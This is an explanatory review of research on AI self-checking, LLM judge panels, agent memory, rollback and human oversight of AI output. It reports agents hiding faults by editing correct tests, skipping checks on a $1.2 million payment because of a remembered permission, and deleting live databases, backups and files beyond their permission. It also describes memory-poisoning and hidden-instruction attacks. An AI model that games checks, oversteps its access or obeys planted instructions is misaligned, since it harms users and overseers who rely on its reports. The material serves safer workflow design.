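Most leading models now reason before they answer, and this has removed much of the blind spot. Tsui found that it was small in reasoning models and sometimes negative, meaning that a model recovered from its own errors more often than from a user's. Qwen3 32B can run with reasoning on or off. After an error in its own reply, it reached the right answer 4.5 per cent of the time with reasoning off and 89.4 per cent with it on. With reasoning off, adding the word "Wait" raised the rate from 4.5 to 79.3 per cent.

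Chen and colleagues found more mixed results. DeepSeek-R1 named the planted error in every trial, wherever the error appeared. Qwen3 30B, with reasoning enabled, named only 53.3 per cent of the errors in its own reasoning. Presenting the errors as memory entries raised that rate by 30 percentage points.

Reasoning has not removed a related bias that appears when a model rates its own finished work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5, on tasks such as fixing faults in real software. Each model rated its own work either in the conversation that had produced it or in a new one. Models rated a working piece of code above a failing one 99 per cent of the time in a new conversation, but 89 per cent of the time in the same reply that produced the code. The inflated ratings went mainly to code that failed. In another test, the bias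 made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files.

Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently improve its results. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, so the size of the bias in today's models is unknown.

Telling a model "you wrote this" usually changed its ratings by less than half a point out of ten. The bias came from where the work appeared in the conversation. Labels may matter more when a model faces an argument. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models changed their answers an average of 7.1 percentage points more often when the prompt described a counterargument as their own earlier output.

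The bias is also easy to miss in testing. When models rated code by other models, their ratings stayed 99 per cent accurate even when the code appeared where their own earlier reply would be. A company that tests its checker on a fixed set of mistakes the model didn't make will therefore overestimate how well the model checks its own work.

### What a fresh session can and cannot fix

The simplest remedy is to open a new conversation and show the model only the finished work. Khullar and colleagues found that this avoids most of the bias. But an impartial reviewer can still miss errors. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in a total of 30 code samples, technical documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review the material in four ways.

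| Review | Planted errors found | Flags that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| New session, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Same session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% |

A review in a new session clearly beat a second review in the old one on a score that combines both columns, though the language of the review also differed. The new-session review was not significantly better than a single review in the old session. Song first reported that it was, but withdrew the claim after finding that one run's records could not be verified. The last column may make all four look worse than they were, because a flag that matched no planted error counted as false even if it pointed to a real fault in the original.

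All four kinds of review missed more than 70% of the errors. Starting a new session for the review is easy and worthwhile, but it doesn't give the model any new knowledge.

### How much does a second model add?

Another model may have knowledge that the author model lacks. Suppose that two checks each miss 20 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.20 × 0.20, or 4 per cent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for checks that are not independent:

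share of errors both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, and *r* is the correlation between the misses. *r* is 0 if a miss by one check doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, and 1 if both checks miss exactly the same errors. If each check misses 20 per cent of errors and *r* is 0.4, the two together miss 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.104, or about 10 per cent. The table shows what happens to 1,000 errors when one check alone would miss 200.

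| Correlation | Errors that the second check finds among the 200 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 128 | 72 |
| 0.4 | 96 | 104 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 136 |
| 1 | 0 | 200 |

With a correlation of 0.4, the second check would still detect 80 per cent of all 1,000 errors if tested on its own. But it finds only 48 per cent of the errors that the first check missed, which are the ones it was added to catch.

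By the same formula, halving the correlation from 0.4 to 0.2 reduces the errors left from 104 to 72. Keeping the correlation at 0.4 but replacing one check with one that misses 10 per cent of errors instead of 20 reduces them to 68. A more accurate checker can therefore help as much as a more independent one.

Many designers try to reduce the correlation by choosing a checker from another developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, judging the same true and false claims. They extracted each model's verdict from its internal activity using simple classifiers called probes. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The models' accuracy also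 mattered, and it varied widely between pairs.

Most organisations have no answer key from which to calculate the correlation in their own work. As a partial substitute, Gorbett and colleagues suggest giving both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which statement is true. In written answers, this exposed 30 to 78 per cent of the shared errors. It cannot expose the rest, in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

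### Nine judges and about two votes

Shared errors also limit panels of LLM judges. A formula from survey statistics converts a panel of *k* judges into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × mean correlation)

Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are uncorrelated and as one vote if their errors are perfectly correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size would have fewer than 2.6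 effective votes.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8 per cent. If the judges had erred independently, the vote should have been right on about 94 per cent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people also disagreed about many of them. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. When the models had to pick the better of two chatbot answers, a typical task for an LLM judge, the panel had 1.99 effective votes.

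Kohli tried several remedies. Limiting the panel to the best judge from each developer lowered the number to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely changed the results. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of all.

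### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a professional field. The study gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. The table shows its result beside four of Kohli's.

| Task | Models voting | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
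| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison in the last column is slightly unfair to voting, because identifying the best model requires an answer key. Voting did better than the average model on both tests, where the average model was right on 67.5 per cent of the main sentence pairs and about 75 per cent of the Colombian questions. So voting offers some protection to an organisation that doesn't know which model to trust. If the organisation can test the models on a few hundred questions with known answers, it may do better using the most accurate one alone.

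Voting failed on Colombian law partly because weak models' votes counted as much as strong models' votes, and partly because the models often made the same mistakes. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A few questions were unfair because they depended on a document the models had not received or on a ruling later than their training data. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the votes did not show which model was right.

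The clustering also occurs outside law. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of general-knowledge questions with four options, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of accurate models with nothing obvious in common. Some of that agreement may be harmless, because good models will agree on a correct answer that the answer key wrongly marks as an error. Where the shared answers are real errors, replacing two weak checkers with two strong ones leaves fewer errors, but those that remain are more likely to be shared.

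An LLM judge used as a gate will pass a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Kim, Garg and colleagues saw this when they used one model's answers to mark other models. The marks were too high for models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same developer as the judge, and too low for more accurate models, because the judge marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

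### Pooling flags instead of counting votes

Results were more encouraging in a study where models searched for errors instead of voting on an answer. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering the text and some by deleting a crucial passage. General-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools then examined the papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors, and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

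Pooling the models' flags can catch a problem that only one model notices, whereas a majority vote catches it only if most of them do. Suppose that nine models review the rural clinic's grant application and two notice that donors restricted its reserves. A vote would go against the clinic, seven to two. If the workflow pools the flags instead, the programme officer receives a note about the footnote. The officer can then open the accounts and see that the two models were right, without having to decide which models to believe.

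For the same reason, the 98.4 per cent in the Colombian test is less useful than it looks. Pooling the models' answers would produce a short list that nearly always included the right one, but somebody would still have to look up the law to choose from it. Pooling works best when the models flag things that are hard to think of but easy to check.

When combining results from several systems, the most useful addition is a system that finds different errors, even if it finds fewer overall. Refine.ink, a commercial tool, found only 57 errors, but it added more to the best model's total than any other system did. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. Refine.ink costs about $50 a paper, while GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30.

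The systems still missed some of the same errors. If they had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have found all 100 between them. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something that a careful reader would expect to see.

Pooling collects every system's mistaken flags along with its correct ones. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the 11 systems in the main comparison made 3,641, or about 364 a paper, including duplicates. Many of the comments that matched no planted error may have been right, because the original papers had faults too. Litvak did not count the false alarms, so the test can't show how much of a reviewer's time it would take to get the extra 22 errors that pooling found.

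## What do memory and checkpoints change?

Suppose the foundation reverses the clinic's refusal and apologises. With single prompts, the next request starts from scratch, so the model may miss the next footnote in the same way. A workflow with memory can carry the correction into later cases, but it can carry a mistake forward just as easily, as it did with last year's note about the clinic's registration. Checkpoints let people stop work that began from a wrong premise, or undo some of it.

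### Three places to keep information

| Kind of memory | Example at the foundation | What it buys | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running context, the conversation that the model rereads before each reply | Messages with the clinic about its budget | Consistent answers, with no need to repeat facts | An early wrong guess becomes the premise of later replies |
| Shared working files | The form with the extracted facts | No repeated work, and a record that an auditor can inspect | One wrong entry reaches every step that reads the file |
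| Notes kept between sessions | The note about the lapsed registration | Corrections and preferences carry over to new cases | Old facts outlive their truth, details of one case leak into another, and planted text persists |

The notes that an agent writes for itself make a poor audit record because they leave out so much. *DyadMem* (2026) tested 20 models and found that the open-weight ones stored on average only 15.1 per cent of what they should have kept. Given the right memories, the models answered 79 to 96 per cent of questions correctly. When they had to build and update the memories themselves, open-weight models averaged 48 per cent and proprietary models 57 per cent. An organisation that may have to explain a decision therefore needs a separate log of what the model received and did.

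### When a conversation goes wrong early

Information about a case often arrives in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into parts. In one example, the first message says only that Jay wants to know when he will be ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Another model played the user and revealed at most one part per turn.

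The 15 models did 39 per cent worse on average when they received the instruction in parts over several messages than when they received it complete. When they received all the parts as a list in one message, they kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so the splitting itself did little harm. With the parts spread over several messages, their best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models tended to guess missing details, propose a full answer too early and then rely on it. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, had the same problem.

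Reminders helped only partly. When the simulated user restated every part at the end of the conversation, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6. It scored 90.9 when it received the same parts as a list in a new conversation. The 14-point difference probably came from the wrong guesses still in the original conversation.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The size of the loss varied with the model and the task, and a high score on complete instructions did not predict a small loss. They then replayed the conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged", which raised scores by only 2.7 points out of 100 on average.

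Replacing one reply at a time revealed more. Of 237 conversations that had gone badly, 63.7 per cent improved after at least one replacement, although most replacements changed nothing. Each conversation got about six attempts, so some of the improvements may be due to chance. Still, the harm seems to come from particular replies, which a general rule such as "delete old messages" would not target.

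Researchers disagree about why models perform worse when a request arrives piecemeal. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models keep their ability but misread what the user wants. Training can remove much of the problem, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained open-weight models to answer piecemeal requests as they would answer complete ones, and the models regained 92 to 100 per cent of their performance on complete requests.

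Evidence from other kinds of conversation is mixed. On real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, though follow-up questions may be harder. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 6.1 points by the second follow-up in *ToolTurns* (2026), but the judge could not see evidence from earlier steps, which may explain part of the drop. In *MIRAGE* (2026), GPT-5 kept 94 per cent of its correct answers late in a long conversation. Length alone may therefore do less harm than a wrong answer that later replies build on.

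Later requests can also damage finished work. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models revised programs over eight rounds of requests. Depending on the model, 40 to 73 per cent of the programs lost something that had worked, and the models rarely restored it in later rounds. This resembles the corruption of documents over long chains of edits, and the same kind of gate would help. After each change, software can rerun the checks that the earlier version passed.

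### Do models repeat the errors they see?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task so simple that it required no planning or knowledge. A list gives each of 100 five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

The models became less accurate as they went along. Most of them did the first step almost perfectly. If every step had stayed 99 per cent accurate, half the runs would have lasted about 69 turns without an error (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50), but fewer than half of the runs by the best model, Qwen3 32B, lasted 15 turns.

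To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models handled a long history of correct answers better, but wrong answers in the history still reduced their accuracy. Telling models to check their earlier totals did not fully solve the problem. Removing old turns from the conversation worked better, but it suits only tasks that no longer depend on those turns.

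Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This is good news for current systems, most of which reason before they answer. However, the test counts a step as correct if the model adds the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a model can pass while carrying an error forward. In the foundation's workflow, a reasoning model might do every later calculation correctly but base them all on the wrong budget of $80,000.

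Long tasks also remain hard for newer models. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models build working 3D scenes in code, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-step tasks as on short ones. The decline was smallest when the same model ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, so the software around a model can affect how well it handles long tasks. Longer tasks are also harder in themselves, so memory is probably only part of the explanation.

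### What should an agent store?

Many agents keep a library of finished tasks and look up similar ones when a new task arrives. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, using three agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified network attacks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right under different rules for storing its work.

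| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the examples it started with | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every finished task | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Tasks that an LLM judge approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Tasks whose results matched the known answers | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, minus entries that later led to poor results | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

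Agents that added everything to their library did worse than agents that added nothing new. The agents tended to copy what they had done in similar cases, so a wrong result led to more wrong results, which then entered the library. With a strict check on what was added, the health-records agent more than doubled its accuracy, a kind of gain that isn't possible with a single prompt.

Real workflows rarely have known answers to compare with, so the row with the LLM judge is closer to what most organisations could manage. The judge helped with health records but not with driving. Letting it decide what to delete was also risky. On network attacks, this lowered accuracy from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent, probably because it removed useful examples. The foundation could wait to add a past decision to its library until an officer has compared it with the application, and remove it if a complaint later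 proves it wrong.

### A permission that spreads

A remark that is true and harmless in one session can also become a bad memory in a later one. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do small coding chores such as deleting old files. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother. The agent then wrote a note for future sessions, which the researchers loaded into a new session with a much riskier task.

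In one of these tasks, a user asks the agent to apply the settings for a month-end payment run. The settings send about $1.2 million to an external account that nobody has verified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the account in all ten runs without the note, but applied the settings in all ten runs with it.

The next table shows the share of runs in which each model acted without the necessary check across 100 simulated high-stakes requests from everyday life. In the middle column, the model received the full conversation about the chore instead of its own note.

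| Model | No memory | Full conversation | Its own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | under 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke this failure, so the rates do not show how often it happens in ordinary use. Models differed widely, and Fable 5 largely avoided the problem. Reading the notes in advance would not reliably identify the dangerous ones, because notes that an AI judge rated fairly narrow still led to unsafe acts 79 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the broadest.

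Memory can also bias a checker's judgments. When some users described how uncritical feedback had hurt them, the agents made a note to be rigorous. In later sessions, Opus 4.7 reported flaws in about 60 per cent of sound arguments, up from about 1 per cent. After a user asked for kindness, several models missed more errors in mathematics. An LLM judge that remembers one applicant's complaint could therefore become too harsh or too lenient with the next.

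In another experiment, the agents rightly repaired outdated software tests, but their notes then led them to change correct tests that had exposed real faults. Sonnet 5 hid the fault in 82 per cent of cases with its notes and 3 per cent without them. Fable 5 hid it in 5 per cent of cases with notes. This is a serious failure in a workflow with gates, because the agent disables the check and the record shows a pass. Keeping the tests where the agent cannot edit them would prevent this.

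These experiments involved no attacker, but an attacker can exploit the same persistence. Liang and colleagues cite MINJA, an attack that gets an agent to store malicious records just by sending it queries. If an applicant hides an instruction in a grant application, the instruction can affect only that application when each one is reviewed in its own prompt, but a workflow that copies the instruction into its notes may follow it in every later case.

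### When old facts outlive their truth

People often reveal a change without mentioning the old fact it replaces. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The assistant should realise that the user can't cycle for now. *STALE* tests assistants on 400 such cases, each with a direct question, a question that assumes the old fact is still true, and a practical request such as planning the week's commute.

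The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2 per cent right overall. When the new information concerned the same fact as the old, it identified the change in 92 per cent of direct questions but corrected a false assumption only 30 per cent of the time. A request that assumes the old fact can therefore lead the model to keep using it. If the foundation's drafting prompt asks the model to explain how the rules apply to a clinic "with a lapsed registration", the model may not check whether the registration is still lapsed.

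Having the new fact in memory did not ensure a correct answer. The memory system LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5 per cent of the questions with a false assumption, but still answered 99 per cent of those wrongly. The trouble began when it stored the new information. It often found the old entry but marked only 3.3 per cent of such entries as needing an update. Agents can also ignore a correct memory. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), an agent could see the latest value in 55 trials but acted on it in only 30.

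### From saved state to rollback

A careful workflow combines saved states with planned pauses. At the foundation, a payment run could go through five stages.

1. **Saved state.** Before the run, software stores the application files, the rules, the agent's notes and a list of completed actions. If the run crashes after 40 payments, it can resume at the 41st. The notes belong in the saved state because a wrong note would otherwise survive the restoration and cause the same error again.
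2. **Dry run.** The workflow lists what it would do without doing it. An officer who expects to pay the clinic $40,000 can spot the $80,000 before any money moves.
3. **Approval before an irreversible act.** The officer approves a particular amount for a particular recipient. If either changes, the approval lapses. The payment software should enforce this, since an agent that decides for itself when to ask may have a note telling it not to. The approval also has to involve a real examination.
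4. **Staged release.** The foundation sends out a small batch of decisions and waits for complaints before it sends the rest. If a flaw affects 5 per cent of applications, a batch of 20 has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one affected case (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a batch of 50 has a 92 per cent chance. Somebody still has to notice the error.
5. **Rollback.** If something goes wrong, the foundation restores the saved state and corrects the cause before it starts again.

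A dry run protects the real data only if the agent works on a separate copy. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that in September 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds after a user had told it to change only a test copy. It had followed a Windows link between folders out of the copy and into the real files. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in another case that year, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for the test version, and backups restored only part of the data.

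### Nine seconds without a pause

In April 2026, an AI coding agent, Cursor running on a Claude Opus model, wiped the live database of a startup called PocketOS while doing a routine task. According to a post on a programmers' site, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), the agent found an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the database, and deleted the database and its backups. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) also reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

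The most important missing checkpoint was a requirement that a person approve irreversible actions, such as the deletion, before the agent took them. The company also lacked a safe rollback because the agent could access its backups. A key that let the agent read data but not delete it would have prevented the loss without requiring human approval.

A similar accident in November ended better, though the agent's mistake was just as bad. During a job that involved renumbering pages, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Cross reports that the files could be recovered only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them.

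### Undoing a record and undoing an effect

Dropbox could reverse the deletion because everything that mattered was still inside a computer system. Many consequential tasks end outside one.

| Action | What a rollback restores | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The entry in the payer's accounts | The money is in someone else's account |
| Refusal letter | The status of the application | The applicant has read it and may have given up or made other plans |
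| Publication | The earlier version of the web page | Readers remember it, and other sites may have copied it |

A rollback can make things worse if the restored record no longer matches what has happened. Suppose the foundation pays the clinic, finds a fault in the file and restores the state from before the payment. The restored record shows no payment, so the next run pays the clinic again. To prevent this, the workflow can keep its list of completed payments outside the state it restores and give each payment a unique reference that the bank will accept only once.

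Once a payment, letter or publication has gone out, correcting it takes a new action, such as requesting repayment, sending a corrected letter or publishing a correction. These actions take time and may fail, so the strictest check belongs just before anything goes out, while earlier steps can rely more on saved states.

### How well do the defences work?

One defence is to record the document, page and date each stored fact came from. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave four small Qwen3 models an outdated note alongside a current record. Adding such details to the memory improved accuracy in all four. But the largest model, which ignored a plain outdated note every time, followed it every time when the researchers made it look newer and more credible. A workflow could create this problem by itself if it dates a note by when it last saved the file rather than when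 somebody last confirmed the fact.

Resolving the conflict before giving the model the memory worked best, and brought all four models close to perfect accuracy. Chao and colleagues used a similar idea in a prototype that keeps old facts, replaces them or marks them as outdated whenever new information arrives. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score on their test from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. But on practical requests it scored only 32 to 43 per cent, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without the prototype.

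Expiry dates suit facts with a known lifespan, such as a registration that needs renewing every year, but they don't help when a fact changes early. The evidence for expiry dates is indirect. Xiong and colleagues deleted entries that their health-records agent rarely used, which cut its library from 1,012 entries to 302 without lowering its accuracy. That rule depended on use rather than age, and it could delete a rarely needed fact that matters a great deal when it does come up.

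A reviewer with a fresh context avoids the wrong guesses in an old conversation. The 14-point gap for GPT-4o supports this, although that model is now old. Song's tests showed that such a reviewer can still miss most errors. The reviewer also needs the original documents, because if it receives the previous agent's notes, it starts from the same mistakes.

Liang and colleagues provide some evidence for going back to the source instead of relying on a summary. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 34 per cent of runs when it had the full conversation and 79 per cent when it had its own note, but for Opus 4.8 the two rates were about equal. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), access to documents improved the models' answers, but they still did worse when a question arrived over several turns, and the drop was largest with the best search method.

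To keep permissions from spreading to other tasks, Liang and colleagues suggest storing each permission with the task it applied to, and asking the user again before a remembered preference allows an irreversible act. They did not test either measure, and their results give a reason for caution about the first. Even when given the full conversation, which showed exactly what the user had allowed, most of the models acted without checking more often than they did with no memory.

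## How well do human reviewers catch AI errors?

If a model misreports the clinic's $40,000 as $80,000 and the source check misses it, only the programme officer at the approval checkpoint can still stop the payment. Researchers have tested doctors, radiologists, software testers and online workers in similar positions by planting errors for them to find. Detection rates ranged from 82 per cent for mistyped numbers shown beside their source to about 5 per cent for dangerous commands late in a long session.

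### Four faulty messages among eighteen

Many US patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and more than 100 health systems use AI to help staff answer. The AI drafts a reply, which a doctor reads, edits if necessary and sends. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 test by Biro and colleagues with 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each physician handled 18 simulated messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors: one misspelled a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

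On average, the 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35 to 45 per cent sent the faulty drafts without any edits. So for each error, at least a fifth of the physicians edited the message but left the error in. A log of edits would record those messages as reviewed. In a survey afterwards, 90 per cent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance.

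Biro's study was a small simulation with no real patients. In practice, doctors seem to change the drafts a lot. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports on an analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, in which the drafts often lacked clinical context that the doctor had to add. But Biro's physicians showed that someone can rewrite a message and still miss the most dangerous error in it.

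### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews this experiment along with later work.

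| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Sánchez cautions that the AI was simulated, its error rate was far higher than that of real products, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

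The problem is harder to notice when the AI makes fewer errors. If 3 per cent of its suggestions were wrong instead of 30, the moderately experienced group would be right about 80 per cent of the time overall (0.97 × 81.3 + 0.03 × 24.8). A hospital that tracked only this average would see almost nothing wrong, although its radiologists would still miss three-quarters of the AI's errors.

An AI can also mislead a reviewer by failing to mark a problem. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. They found a median of 71 per cent of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark when they worked without the prompts, and 39 per cent when they worked with them. The study was small and the test set contained unusually many AI errors, but the result is relevant to any workflow that highlights problems for a person. If the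 foundation's software highlights doubtful entries on the form, the officer may look less closely at everything else.

People seem to treat human advice in much the same way. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Replacing the AI with a junior colleague would therefore not necessarily make the senior reviewer more careful.

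Training does not reliably prevent reviewers from missing AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group with unaltered recommendations. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it cannot show whether they would have done worse.

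### Which errors people can see

The largest of these experiments used a much simpler task. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas emissions figures. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, which the participant marked correct or incorrect. The rules for judging the value were at the bottom of the screen, so reviewers had everything they needed in view.

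| Error in the suggested value | Share of participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented number | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Real number that broke one of the rules | 31% |

The participants compared numbers well but interpreted them poorly. In another case, the suggestion was right, but seeing why required specialist knowledge, and only 21 per cent accepted it. In the grant application, an officer with the budget page open would probably notice that the $80,000 figure is wrong. The error in the $310,000 in reserves is harder to catch, because the figure matches the accounts and the officer would need both a footnote and a rule to see that it is wrong.

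Beck and colleagues also required half the participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more errors through but also wrongly rejected fewer correct values. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the others, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite the experiment in *International AI Safety Report* as evidence that extra effort makes people less likely to correct an AI. They are right, but accuracy barely changed because the effort discouraged bad corrections as well as good ones. Whether to require that effort depends on whether accepting a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a correct one. For example, refusing a payment that cannot be reversed should be easier than approving it.

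Among participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those more sceptical of AI caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. Offering a small bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect.

### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

Coding agents generate more approval requests than almost any other software. Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file, which could mean dozens or hundreds of requests a day. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most of its subscribers. In this mode, a classifier model decides in place of the user by sorting actions into acceptable and dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence for the change.

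Users had been approving 97 per cent of individual permission requests, but they rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans Claude showed them for approval. The 97 per cent approval rate alone is little evidence that users were careless, because most commands are harmless and a perfectly careful user might approve just as many.

In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers' detection rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

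Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other two entries in this table follow from those totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

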